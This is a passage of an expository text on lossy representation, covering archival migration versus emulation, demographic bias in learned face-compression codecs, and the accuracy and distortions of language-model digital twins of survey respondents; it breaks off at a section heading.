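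Old cinema film illustrates the model. Nitrate film decays, so conservators copy it to a more stable material such as videotape. The source changes from film to tape, and the process changes from a projector and screen to a video player and television. If the moving image keeps the characteristics that matter, viewers get an equivalent performance. In the same way, an archive can replace both the file and the software and still have an authentic record.

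The Australian archivists called the characteristics that matter the record's "essence", a term that serves much the same purpose as a list of significant properties. For a word-processor document, the essence may include the text, bold type, fonts, layout, colour and embedded pictures. It does not include the program's toolbars or the order of bytes in the file. Heslop and colleagues admitted that deciding the essence "is not a science". They wanted archivists to record their decisions so that later researchers could see what an archive had tried to keep.

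Archivists would work out the essence for each kind of record, such as e-mails or word-processor documents. That could be difficult because, as Heslop and colleagues noted, a document's revisions may be crucial in one business setting and trivial in another. Revisions are probably trivial in a canteen menu but may be crucial in an assessment of a child's safety, although both are word-processor documents.

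To reduce the number of conversions, the archives planned to convert each record only once, into a format based on XML, a public standard for labelling the parts of a document. They would keep the file they received beside the new version, so that if a researcher doubted the conversion, somebody could repeat it and check the result. This is a safeguard, but running the same converter again would reproduce any systematic mistake, such as dropping revisions. To discover such a mistake, a researcher would need another program that can read the old file, or an emulator.

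InterPARES, an international research project on electronic records, went further, concluding in its *Research Questions and Findings of the Preservation Task Force* that people can preserve only the ability to reproduce an electronic record, not the record itself. A person can't read the stored file directly, so every reading depends on a process that produces the document again. InterPARES therefore wanted the chain of custody, which shows who held a paper record, to also cover the processes that store and retrieve an electronic one. A complete account of the assessment would name the converter as well as the archive.

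Becker agrees with the finding but doubts that an archive preserves even the ability to reproduce its records. Archivists keep redesigning the systems that do this, so the ability keeps changing.

Becker also describes a 2012 paper in which Mark Guttenbrunner and Andreas Rauber argue that migration and emulation differ less than they seem to. Emulation replaces some of the software and hardware a document depends on, while migration replaces the data and the software, but both aim to reproduce the same object in a new environment. In art conservation, DOCAM's *From emulation to migration* also describes strong similarities in how the two methods affect an artwork's integrity and authenticity.

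Emulation still has one practical advantage over conversion, because it leaves the original file intact. If an emulator displays the assessment wrongly, a better emulator can correct the error. But if an archive converts the assessment and throws the original away, nobody can recover the manager's revision from the PDF. The Australian plan to keep both files removes most of this advantage, as long as someone can still read the original.

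### Evidence for a copy

If every reading produces the document afresh, an archive needs some way to show that what a reader sees is the 1992 assessment. Giaretta, Matthews and colleagues (2009), in *Significant Properties, Authenticity, Provenance, Representation Information and OAIS Information*, use a definition from a draft of the OAIS standard, in which an object's authenticity is the degree to which evidence supports the belief that it is what its keeper says it is. An archive therefore can't settle the question by labelling a file authentic, because each user has to judge how strong the evidence is.

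Some of the evidence for authenticity is technical, such as a checksum, which is a short value that a program computes from a file's bits. If an archive computes it again ten years later and gets the same value, the bits have almost certainly stayed the same. Archives do have to watch for advances that make a particular method of computing checksums insecure. A matching checksum also only covers the time since somebody first computed the value, so it cannot show that the file was genuine when it reached the archive.

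To judge whether a copy is authentic, users need its provenance, the documented history of where the record came from, who has held it and what anyone has changed. The archive is responsible for this history once it receives the record, and whoever supplied the record should provide the earlier part. Giaretta and colleagues point out that two copies with identical bits can differ in authenticity if one curator took more care than the other. A copy of the assessment that came straight from the council deserves more trust than one found on an unlabelled disk, even if their checksums match.

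Migration makes the checksum useless for comparing the two versions. When a curator converts a Word file to PDF, the new file has a different checksum whether the conversion was perfect or disastrous. Giaretta and colleagues describe what the curator might do instead:

- confirm that the words are the same in both files
- see whether the pages look reasonably consistent
- make sure that text emphasised by colour or highlighting in Word is still emphasised in some suitable way in the PDF

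The curator then documents the checks, so that later users can judge how much they prove.

The PDF of the assessment could pass all three of the curator's checks. Its visible text matches the Word file's. The dates also match if the curator opens the Word file on the day of the conversion, because both files then show that day's date. The bold sentence is still bold. The PDF lacks the revisions, but none of the checks covers them. In compression terms, the checks form a distortion measure that assigns zero distortion to the loss of the revisions.

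The right checks depend on the material. Giaretta and colleagues also consider converting an astronomical image from one scientific format to another. The converted image can look the same on a screen and still be useless for research, so the curator has to compare the value of every pixel, its coordinates and the units of measurement. The curator could instead just document that a trusted program did the conversion, but that is weaker evidence. Knight's tests of e-mail software give some reason for caution, since one program lost many of the messages.

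### The Transformational Information Property

The OAIS standard distinguishes reversible from non-reversible transformations. A reversible transformation maps one-to-one back to the original representation, so an archive can reasonably assume that it has lost no information. Any transformation without that guarantee is non-reversible.

Converting plain English text from ASCII, an old character code, to the newer Unicode is a simple example of a reversible conversion. Every ASCII character has a Unicode equivalent, so a program can convert the text back and compare it with the original. Rothenberg wanted archives to translate the explanatory notes in his packages only reversibly, and to save both versions and the translation rules so that sceptical readers could repeat the test. The assessment's conversion to PDF is not reversible, because no program can recover the deleted word "hit" from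 a page that says "argued with".

A Transformational Information Property is one whose preservation an archive regards as "necessary but not sufficient" to verify that a non-reversible transformation has adequately preserved the information. Giaretta and colleagues presented the term in 2009 as a more precise replacement for one common use of "significant property". CINES's *OAIS v2 released* records that the term entered the second edition of the OAIS standard.

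Suppose the archive chooses the assessment's wording as such a property. The conversion has failed if the PDF's wording differs, but it could have lost something else even if the wording matches. A curator can strengthen the evidence by checking more properties, though no finite list of passed checks proves that nothing important has been lost.

Giaretta and colleagues point out that a property can also survive while its meaning is lost. Suppose that social workers in this council put unproven allegations in bold. The PDF keeps the bold type, but a reader who doesn't know the convention may take a bold allegation for the most firmly established finding in the assessment. The archive has to keep an explanation of the convention with the file, and may have to revise that explanation as its readers' knowledge changes.

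### Foresight or a faithful machine

A curator who migrates the assessment to a new format has to guess what later readers will want from it, choose which properties to check, and notice any problem before the old version becomes unreadable. Archives usually convert files in batches, so a mistake can affect a large collection at once. Heslop and colleagues warned that digital material can change with little or no trace, and expected tests of whether a record had kept its essence to be costly and inexact.

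Emulation requires less foresight about any particular document, but the emulator has to reproduce the old computer accurately. Someone has to decide which of that computer's features matter, obtain the right to use its software, and rebuild the emulator when computers change. Granger doubted that a single specification could cover multimedia, given how many different CD-ROM drives, sound cards and speakers people had used.

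An old machine may also need someone who knows how to use it. Granger describes an experiment by Seamus Ross and Ann Gow, who used a modern PC to run software from tapes for the Sinclair Spectrum, a 1980s home computer. They played the tapes on an ordinary cassette recorder, and an expert could tell by ear whether a tape belonged to the Spectrum or to an earlier Sinclair model, which was knowledge the emulator did not contain.

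The council's archive could make a PDF of the family's assessment for everyday reading, keep the Word file untouched, and record when and how it made the conversion. The PDF would be enough to answer the questions the curator foresaw. If the son later asked whether anyone had softened the account of what his father did, the archive would need the Word file and software that could still open it.

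## Faces compressed to very few bits

Converting the family's assessment to PDF lost the manager's revision, but the date was the only made-up detail in the result. A learned image codec, which compresses pictures with neural networks, can introduce many more. If the file is small enough, the face can look clear and natural but have skin, hair or eyes that the person in the photograph doesn't have.

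### How a learned codec works

A codec is an encoder paired with a decoder. Engineers designed both parts of JPEG by hand. In a learned codec, both parts are neural networks, and developers train them together on many images.

Suppose someone compresses a passport photograph, x. The encoder converts it into a list of numbers. The codec then quantises the list, rounding each number to one of a limited set of values. Rounding discards information, because two slightly different faces can end up with the same list. The codec then packs the rounded list, ẑ, into a file without losing anything more. When someone opens the file, the decoder converts ẑ into a reconstruction, x̂.

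During training, software repeatedly adjusts both networks to reduce a single score, called the loss. Qiu, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Gone With the Bits*, write it as

D(x, x̂) + λR(ẑ).

D measures distortion, usually as the average squared difference between pixels. R is the file size in bits, and λ sets how much extra distortion the developers will accept to save one bit. A large λ produces small files and poor copies.

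Training also stores information in the decoder about what faces generally look like. This information doesn't count towards the size of any file, but the decoder uses it on every file it opens.

A simplified example shows what happens when the file runs out of bits. Suppose the code for a photograph doesn't settle how light the person's skin is. Among the training images that fit the code, 80% have a skin brightness of 0.7, on a scale from black at 0 to white at 1, and 20% have a brightness of 0.2. The single value with the lowest average squared error is the mean:

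0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6.

A decoder trained on squared error will therefore tend to output 0.6 for everybody, which is 0.1 too dark for people with lighter skin and 0.4 too light for people with darker skin. The decoder replaces the missing information with what is typical of its training images, so its errors are largest for the people least typical of those images.

### Why a sharp image can be less faithful

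Averaging of this kind also explains why heavily compressed pictures look blurred. If an edge could be in any of several places, averaging the possibilities smears it. Many developers therefore add a term to the loss that rewards realistic images, but this has a drawback.

Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, extended the rate-distortion function to include realism:

R(D, P) = min I(X; X̂), over all ways of producing X̂ from X with average distortion at most D and d(p_X, p_X̂) at most P.

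The new part is d, which measures the statistical difference between the population of reconstructions and the population of real images. If d is zero, nobody could tell the two populations apart. But d doesn't measure how closely a reconstruction matches its own original, so, as Blau and Michaeli point out, a decoder that ignored its input and produced random faces could score perfectly on realism.

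In the skin example, an output of 0.6 fails the realism test because nobody has that brightness. To pass, the decoder has to output 0.7 for 80% of people and 0.2 for the other 20%, and since the code doesn't record skin brightness, it has to choose at random. Every face now has a natural skin tone, but the average squared error has doubled from 0.04 to 0.08, and a person with darker skin has an 80% chance of being reconstructed with light skin.

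Blau and Michaeli proved that perfect realism at most doubles the squared error at a given file size. They also proved that realism trades off against accuracy for almost any distortion measure, including those designed to match human judgement. In their examples, the trade-off is worst at low bit rates. With enough bits, a codec can be both realistic and accurate.

The same thing would happen to the housing register. Assuming that none of the 100 residents needs step-free access takes no storage and is wrong about 3 people. If the office required the register to look like a real one, still with no storage, it would have to mark 3 residents at random. By Blau and Michaeli's formula, the register would then be wrong about nearly 6 people on average. It would also be harder to distrust, because a register with no marks looks suspicious.

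Office scanners made mistakes of this kind without any neural networks. In July 2013 the computer scientist David Kriesel scanned a building plan on a Xerox machine and found that some room sizes had changed. His account, *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* (2013), explains that the software cut each page into small patches, stored one copy of any patches it classified as identical, and reused that copy across the page. Sometimes it matched a 6 with an 8, so a 65 in a table of costs became a crisp 85.

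Kriesel noticed the error in the building plan because a large room was labelled with a smaller area than the room next door, and the error in the table because its figures should have been in ascending order. Xerox eventually confirmed a software bug that was eight years old and affected hundreds of thousands of machines. In 2015 Germany's federal office for information security banned JBIG2, the image format involved, for archiving, although the format also allows software to store the differences between similar patches and so avoid the error. If the digits had been blurred instead, readers would have known to check the original. A wrong face is harder to notice because the surrounding information usually doesn't contradict it.

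### Nine codecs and the features they lost

Qiu and colleagues tested whether learned codecs damage some people's faces more than others'. They trained nine codecs on face photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, then compressed a separate set of faces at several file sizes. In the smallest files, at 0.01 bits per pixel, a whole face takes about 40 bits, as much as five letters of plain text.

The test photographs came from a collection sorted into African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian groups. Other researchers had labelled each face for six visible features, which the paper calls phenotypes: skin type, eye type, hair type, hair colour, lip type and nose type. Skin type used the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest). Qiu and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each feature, ran the classifiers on the reconstructions, and counted how often the results still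 matched the labels. They measured bias as the difference between a classifier's highest and lowest accuracy across the groups.

Among the usual measures of image quality, pixel error and a standard measure of structural similarity were nearly identical for all four groups, and a measure designed to match human perception was only slightly worse for African faces. The classifiers, however, showed that as the files shrank, African faces lost their skin type and hair type much more often than other faces did, and Asian faces lost their eye type. All nine codecs showed the same general pattern.

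Pixel error probably didn't reflect the change in skin tone because a moderate lightening adds little to a total that also includes errors in the hair, the background and every edge. But people can see the lightening, and it can be enough to move someone from one skin type to another.

A codec's design affected which features it distorted most. Three of the nine codecs used diffusion, which builds an image by removing noise step by step. They lightened African skin the most but damaged Asian eyes the least. The one codec trained against a network built to detect fake images did the reverse. A developer who checked only skin would therefore choose a different codec from one who checked only eyes.

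Some of the measured bias came from the classifiers. When Qiu and colleagues blurred the original photographs, the skin classifier assigned more than 30% of African faces to a skin type that is rare in that group, compared with at most 6% for the other groups. So they also had people judge the skin type of 60 African faces, before and after one codec had compressed them to about 0.02 bits per pixel. Participants' ability to identify the original type fell by 32%, and they tended to see the compressed faces as lighter. This is good evidence that the codec changed the faces, but participants saw only African faces, so the test can't show how much of the gap between groups is real.

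Hand-designed compression can have unequal effects too. Yucer, Poyser and colleagues (*Does lossy image compression affect racial bias within face recognition?*, 2022) tested ordinary JPEG on a face recogniser trained on uncompressed images. At the harshest setting, accuracy fell from about 95% to 60% for people with skin type 5, and from about 93% to 72% for people with skin type 1. Part of the cause was that JPEG stores only one colour for each block of four pixels. Its designers chose to discard the other colour detail because human eyes are less sensitive to colour than to brightness, but the recogniser was using some of it. Skipping this step reduced false matches for every feature the researchers examined.

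### Why a balanced training set didn't fix it

More than 70% of the faces in CelebA, the main training set, are white. Qiu and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by training on equal numbers of faces from each racial group, using two other collections. Training on FaceARG reduced the bias for some codecs at medium file sizes, but hardly helped at the smallest sizes. Training on FairFace did not reduce it and sometimes made it worse, possibly because the people in that collection face in more varied directions.

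This may be because a training set balanced by race can still be unbalanced in skin type, the feature that the codec is losing. In the test photographs, most of the African faces are labeled as skin type 5 or 6, while the other three groups are mostly labeled as types 2 to 4. If a training set has equal numbers from all four groups, only about a quarter of its faces have the darkest skin. In the earlier example, raising the share of darker faces from 20% to 25% moves the decoder's best guess from 0.6 to 0.575, which is still much too light for those faces.

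Training on African faces alone didn't remove the bias either. Qiu and colleagues think this is because skin type varies within that group too, so the codec fits the lighter majority. Roughly 58% of the African faces in the test collection have type 5 skin and 39% have type 6. A codec reproduced type 6 skin colour well only when they trained it exclusively on faces with that skin type. This supports the idea that the decoder falls back on what is typical, but such training is hardly a practical remedy. It would require a separate codec for each combination of features, and most photographs have no labels that the software could use to choose the right one.

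More bits would help everyone. With a fixed budget, though, a different training set mostly changes whose features the decoder assumes.

### Writing identity into the loss

Developers can change the distortion measure, D, instead of the training images. If they need a compressed face to remain recognizable as the same person, they can measure that directly.

In *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, Hurtik and Sochor (2026), who work at the face-recognition software company Innovatrics, compressed face photographs for identity documents. A barcode printed on a travel document may have less than a kilobyte for the holder's photograph, and a machine at the border has to compare the decoded picture with the traveller. Hurtik and Sochor tested ten existing codecs at limits of 1,024 and 512 bytes, and trained a new one for the purpose.

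Their loss relies on a face recogniser, a neural network, f, that turns a picture of a face into a list of several hundred numbers. Its own training has taught it to give similar lists to different photographs of one person and dissimilar lists to photographs of different people. One can compare two lists by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The identity loss for a compressed face is then

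1 − cos(f(x), f(x̂)),

which is zero if the recogniser's lists for the original and the reconstruction match perfectly. Hurtik and Sochor added this to three other penalties, for pixel error, structural differences, and distance on LPIPS, a measure of perceptual similarity. They increased the weight of the identity term gradually from zero, because otherwise training could settle on blurred images that happen to satisfy the recogniser. They also let the last stage of the decoder make only small corrections, so that it would sharpen the face in the file and not generate a new one.

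The table compares their codec with four others at 1,024 bytes, on studio portraits of 112 by 112 pixels. A higher pixel score means less pixel error, and lower is better in the other two columns. The recognition error is the error rate at the setting where false matches and false rejections are equally common. Without compression, it was 0.04%.

| Codec | Pixel score (dB) | Perceptual distance (LPIPS) | Recognition error |
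|---|---|---|---|
| WebP | 33.5 | 0.045 | 0.09% |
| JPEG-AI | 33.3 | 0.060 | 0.09% |
| JPEG | 29.3 | 0.103 | 0.25% |
| Hurtik and Sochor's codec | 28.6 | 0.012 | 0.14% |
| JPEG 2000 | 27.8 | 0.241 | 3.23% |

Hurtik and Sochor's codec has about three times the squared pixel error of WebP, but a face recogniser does nearly as well with its images as with WebP's. JPEG 2000 has a similar pixel error to their codec but more than twenty times the recognition error. Their codec also leads on perceptual distance, as expected, since they trained it on that measure.

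The new codec's advantage appears at 512 bytes. Hurtik and Sochor tested everyday photographs with a recogniser that was not used to build the codec, and set it to accept one impostor in 10,000. It wrongly rejected 8.4% of genuine pairs with their codec, 12.4% with JPEG-AI and 29.1% with WebP. They attribute the codec's efficiency to an objective that allocates bits to the parts of a face that carry identity. The size of the network also helped, so the objective may not fully explain the result.

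At 512 bytes, a person's chance of being recognised correctly depended much less on ethnicity with the new codec than with JPEG. The gap in recognition error between the best-served and worst-served ethnic groups was about half a percentage point on three independent recognisers, compared with 8 to 12 points for JPEG.

### What a recogniser's idea of identity leaves out

A useful face recogniser has to give the same answer when people smile, age, change their hair or stand under different lights. An identity loss therefore penalises these changes little or not at all. That's sensible for a border check, but a family keeping the last photograph of a parent might care more about the expression than about whether a machine could match the face to a passport.

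Hurtik and Sochor found that their codec slightly brightened faces in every skin-tone group, and darker skin more so. At 1,024 bytes, brightness increased by 1.28% for the darkest third of skin tones and 0.23% for the lightest third, though software estimated the skin tones. The change did not noticeably affect recognition, so it doesn't show up in the recognition error. The shift is in the same direction as the changes Qiu and colleagues saw but far smaller, as one would expect, since even the 512-byte files have about thirty times as many bits per pixel as the smallest files in Qiu's study.

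Recognisers also differ in the facial information they use to identify people. Hurtik and Sochor's codec reserved 90 to 175 bytes of each file for a short numerical description of the face from the EdgeFace recogniser. This was meant to guarantee that identity would survive even if the picture was badly degraded. When they removed the description and retrained the codec, two unrelated recognisers matched the faces just as well as before, and the pictures improved because the freed bytes went to the image. The description had mainly preserved the information that EdgeFace and closely related recognisers use.

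The description also created a privacy risk. Using only these descriptions from 2,500 photographs, Hurtik and Sochor could tell whether two photographs showed the same person with an error rate of 17%, compared with 50% for guessing. Somebody who collected the codes from different documents could link a person's records without decoding a face. Hurtik and Sochor recommend removing the description or protecting it like any other biometric data.

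### The loss as a list of essential properties

Neither study compares codecs with archives, but a training loss plays much the same role as an archivist's list of significant properties. Training tends to keep a feature if losing it would raise D by more than λ times the number of bits needed to store it. Anything D doesn't measure can be discarded, even if nobody decided it was unimportant.

A loss function, however, is much harder to read than an archivist's list. Anyone can look at Knight's core set for e-mail and see that the date of sending is missing. The formula for an identity loss fits on one line, but what it protects depends on the millions of numbers inside f, and nobody can tell from reading them whether skin tone is protected. The training images and the network's design also matter, because they determine what the decoder substitutes for whatever the file leaves out. Developers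 therefore have to compress real faces and examine the results to learn what their codec preserves.

They also have to decide what to examine. Hurtik and Sochor found the brightening because they checked brightness separately, even though the codec was already passing its recognition tests. They could now modify the loss to penalize changes in skin tone.

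## Language-model copies of survey respondents

When a compressed file leaves out the colour of someone's skin, the decoder fills in what is typical of its training images. A language model can fill in a person's opinions in a similar way. A digital twin is a language model that receives data about one real person and answers new questions as that person would. Researchers hope to use twins to test survey questions or public-health messages before paying people to respond, and companies already sell access to panels of simulated respondents.

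Most twins need no special training. A researcher interviews or surveys someone, then prompts a model with the transcript or answers, an instruction to imitate that person, and a new question. Suppose a nurse named Maria mentions in an interview that she works nights, goes to Mass and has had two bad landlords. If someone then asks her twin whether the city should cap rents, the transcript contains no answer, so the model has to combine what she said with what it has learned about people in general.

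The twin's answer is a reconstruction from the transcript, which is a lossy record of Maria. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) describes every digital twin as "by design a lossy representation", because no set of inputs fully captures a person. In the archivists' terms, a twin is closer to migration than to emulation, since it runs nothing of Maria's own and researchers can judge it only by comparing selected answers with hers.

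### Accuracy divided by consistency

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built language-model copies of 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours, following a script that sociologists had written for another project. The script covered people's life stories, families and work, and their views on subjects such as race and policing. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words, and the model received a person's whole transcript each time it answered a question as that person.

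The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. They also took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five social science experiments. Two weeks later they did everything except the interview again. The repeat was necessary because people don't always give the same answer twice, and it seems unfair to expect a twin to predict someone better than they predict themselves. Park and colleagues therefore used a ratio:

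normalised accuracy = share of a person's answers that the twin matches ÷ share that the person repeats two weeks later.

On the General Social Survey, the twins matched 68.85% of the participants' answers, and the participants repeated 81.25% of their own when asked again. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.85, the paper's best-known result. Twins given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71.

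The score of 0.85 is the share of answers the twins matched, about 69%, divided by the share the participants themselves repeated, about 81%. The twins therefore got about 31 in every 100 answers wrong, not 15. This division gives twins of less consistent people higher scores for the same accuracy. A twin that matches 54% of the answers of someone who repeats only 60% scores 0.90, the same as a twin that matches 81% of the answers of someone who repeats 90%. That is reasonable if people's changes are mostly noise, but the first twin is still wrong far more often. The score also counts every mismatch equally, so missing Maria's lifelong opposition to the death penalty lowers it as much as missing an opinion she will have changed by next week.

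The ratio should also be compared with guessing. The paper's November 2026 revision, retitled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, makes that comparison. It uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and leaves out 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions. The table shows how often each method matched people's answers. Its last column divides each average by 79.5%, the share of answers that people repeated.

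| Source of the answer | Answers matched | Divided by 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Twin with demographic facts only | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Twin with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |

Predicting the most common answer for everybody scores 0.75 without any information about anyone, so the useful range is the 20 points between 59.3% and 79.5%. Demographic facts account for about one of those points, the interview for half of them, and the interview and survey together for two thirds. By this standard, the richer twins contain a good deal of information about particular people. Part of the gain is retrieval, since the interviews directly state the answer to about one survey question in ten. They give the model some basis for inferring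 the answers to about four in ten more.

The multiple-choice survey barely measures how people express themselves. When Park and colleagues replaced each interview with a bullet-point summary of its facts, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. Deleting a random 80% of the transcript reduced it to 67.1%. Someone who wanted to remember Maria would probably object to both changes, but they cause very little distortion as measured by the survey.

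Richer records did not help with the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' choices were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, while using the average choice as the prediction for everyone gave an error of 0.28. Participants' own choices shifted by 0.21 between the two sessions.

Three of the paper's authors have since founded Simile, a company that develops AI simulations of people, and a fourth holds equity in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but revised the paper afterwards.

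### Right on average, wrong about individuals

A set of twins can reproduce a group's average without reproducing the differences between its members. Suppose four people rate a proposal from 1 to 7, and three different sets of twins predict their ratings. Accuracy here is the average error divided by 6, the width of the scale, and subtracted from 1. The correlation is 1 if the twins' ratings rise and fall exactly in step with the people's, and 0 if the two have no linear relation.

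| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Average | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The people | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 | | |
| One guess for everybody | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.75 | counted as 0 |
| Right ratings, wrong people | 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Right order, too high | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5.5 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

A pollster who needs only the average could use either of the first two sets of twins. The set with the right ratings for the wrong people also reproduces the spread of opinion exactly, though Ana's twin likes a proposal that Ana dislikes. The twins in the last row have the same accuracy as the single guess and put people in the right order, but they would badly mislead the pollster about how popular the proposal is.

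Accurate group figures may not require any records of individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that predicts how groups of Europeans answer survey questions without using interviews or individual training records. On questions withheld from its training, about 4.5% of the predicted answers would have had to move to a different option to match the real distribution, compared with 5.6% for a method that relied on national results.

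### Nineteen new studies

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested whether digital twins reproduce the differences between people. They started with Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions each about their background, personality, abilities and economic preferences. To make each twin, they put one person's answers, about 128,000 characters, into the prompt of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of the same people and compared each person's responses with the twin's on 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article. They had registered the outcomes and basic performance measures in advance.

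| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The full record improved accuracy by 0.002 over the demographic facts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It improved the correlation more, but only to 0.20, which is still low. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence. Knowing Maria's 500 answers helped the model only a little in guessing whether she would be above or below her neighbours on a new question.

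Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations for their survey questions, but they calculated them by comparing each person's answers with the twin's across many questions. A twin can score well on that measure by agreeing with the statements most people agree with. Peng and colleagues calculated correlations across people for one question at a time, so giving the most common answers doesn't help a twin's score.

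### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues went on to look for patterns in the twins' errors, and described five.

They call one of these insufficient individuation, meaning that the twins were too much alike. The twins' answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer was closer to the model's answer without personal information (0.175 of the scale away) than to the answer of the person it was imitating (0.252 away). Low variation also affects simulated experiments, because researchers often judge the size of an effect against the variation between people. In the revised paper by Park and colleagues, twins given demographic facts exaggerated the effects in five experiments by a median factor of 8.2. Adding interviews and surveys reduced this to 4.9.

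Peng and colleagues found that the twins also relied on stereotypes. The answers of a twin with the full record differed by only 0.132 of the scale from those of a twin with 14 demographic facts, so they were closer to the stereotype than to the answers of either the person or the generic model. Most of Maria's 500 answers would have moved her twin only slightly from the answers the model would give for a Catholic nurse of her age.

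The third distortion, representation bias, is that twins were more accurate for people with more education and income, and for people with moderate politics who attend religious services moderately often. Average accuracy can hide these differences, as with the housing register. Park and colleagues found that richer records narrowed some of the gaps. The difference in accuracy between education groups fell from 6.9 points to 2.7, which is no larger than the difference in how consistently those groups repeat their own answers. But the gap for religious attendance grew from 2.7 points to 3.9.

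Ideological bias moves many twins in the same direction, so a larger sample of twins would not average it out. Peng's twins were more likely than their human counterparts to think that people are fair and trustworthy, and more willing to pay taxes for healthcare. They were also more comfortable with algorithms that screen job applicants and less bothered by targeted advertising.

The remaining distortion is hyper-rationality, meaning that twins' answers are too well informed and too well reasoned to stand in for those of ordinary people. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, report that in a test of whether an irrelevant number influences people's estimates, twins running on one model correctly answered that Africa has 54 countries 99.95% of the time. In a vaccine scenario, about 45% of people typically refuse because harm from acting feels worse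 than harm from doing nothing, but only between 0.2% and 9.4% of the twins refused.

The models may also reproduce the results of famous experiments from their training data. Peng's twins showed a strong default effect, a tendency to stick with the preselected option, in a classic version of the test but not in a new one. A twin that shows a well-known human bias may therefore be reproducing published research rather than predicting the person. Park and colleagues measured eight distortions, and richer records reduced all of them except hyper-rationality.

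Zhang and Ma also tested whether a twin's answers fit together as a person's do. A personality test adds up answers to several questions, such as how often someone worries or feels low, to score a trait such as neuroticism. Before comparing two groups' scores, psychologists check for metric invariance, which means that each question is related to the trait about equally strongly in both groups. No comparison between twins and people met this condition. More than half the questions differed in how strongly they were related to the trait, and the relationship was often stronger among the twins.

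Park and colleagues found a similar pattern in political and social attitudes. The average correlation between pairs of survey answers was 0.12 among people, 0.36 among twins given demographic facts, and 0.21 among twins given interviews and surveys. Opinions were too strongly correlated even among the best-informed twins. A town simulated with them would have too few residents with unexpected combinations of views, even if each opinion had about the right number of supporters.

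### Why a longer record may not help

An obvious response to Peng's results is to collect more about each person. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, examined why this often disappoints. They split each answer into four parts:

answer = average answer to the question + the person's general tendency + the person's response to this particular question + noise.

Suppose people rate a new bus lane from 0 to 100 and the average is 50. Maria gives it 72 today and 68 next month. Her answers average 70, so she seems to rate it consistently about 20 points higher than other people do, with about 2 points of apparent noise either way. If she rates most things 3 points above average, the other 17 points reflect her view of this bus lane.

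A general record of Maria can reveal the 3 points fairly easily, but it will reveal the 17 only if it includes something related to buses or traffic. Ahn and colleagues found that most of the stable differences between people are of this specific kind. They used data from the same participant pool as Peng's team, whose members had answered 49 of the questions twice, about four weeks apart. After subtracting each question's average, 39% of the remaining variation was noise, 6% was general tendency and 55% was specific to the question. The twins recovered about a tenth of the specific part. People's own earlier answers recovered 58% of it, so unpredictability alone can't explain what the twins missed.

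Ahn and colleagues also compared twins with a very simple method that predicted each person's answer from the average of other people's answers to the same question. The average was more accurate in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. In the data with repeated answers, the average reached 92.6% of people's own consistency and the twins reached 89.0%. The average has an unfair advantage because it requires other people to have already answered the question, and twins are supposed to save the expense of asking them. But the comparison shows that a twin can score close to 90% on normalised accuracy without capturing anything distinctive about the person.

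It is less clear whether the missing information was absent from the records or the models failed to use it. Twins given Peng's full records explained 4.4% of the variation between people on new questions. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, explained 9.0% using the same records, though it had learned from other participants' answers to those questions. The records therefore held more information than the twins extracted. Relevance also mattered. In the repeated data, the specific information the twins recovered accounted for 13.4% of the variation on ten policy questions, but only 0.4% on 29 other questions.

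Further training made the twins more humanlike as a group, but each twin resembled its own person less. When Peng's team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, the variation among twins rose from 63% of the human level to 93%. But Ahn and colleagues found that the twins recovered people's specific views less than half as well as before. Blau and Michaeli's image decoders can fail in the same way, producing a realistic population of faces in which many don't match any actual person.

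Extra information helped much more in Kinzinger and Hartmann's study. They built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running survey not designed for this purpose. The smallest record contained 38 basic facts, and the largest added answers to 728 questions. The twins answered 183 questions that the researchers had held back. The best accuracy was 78.8% and the best correlation was 0.59, on measures closely based on Peng's. One model's accuracy rose from about 65% with no information about the person to 76% with the full record.

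The difference probably comes largely from the questions. Kinzinger and Hartmann divided one survey at random, so a twin that had to predict an answer about housing or migration had usually seen other answers on the same subject. Peng's participants faced entirely new studies. Kinzinger and Hartmann also found diminishing returns, with three quarters of the questions providing most of the benefit. Choosing the questions on which people differed most worked no better than choosing at random.

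They also compared storing a person's original questions and answers with storing a short description condensed from them. The original answers gave higher accuracy for all three models they tested, by more than 8 percentage points for the model with the best score. The correlations hardly differed between the two formats. The summaries seem to have kept enough to place people relative to one another but lost detail that the twins needed for exact answers. In Peng's tests, though, shortening the record to about a tenth of its length made very little difference.

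### An imitation game among friends

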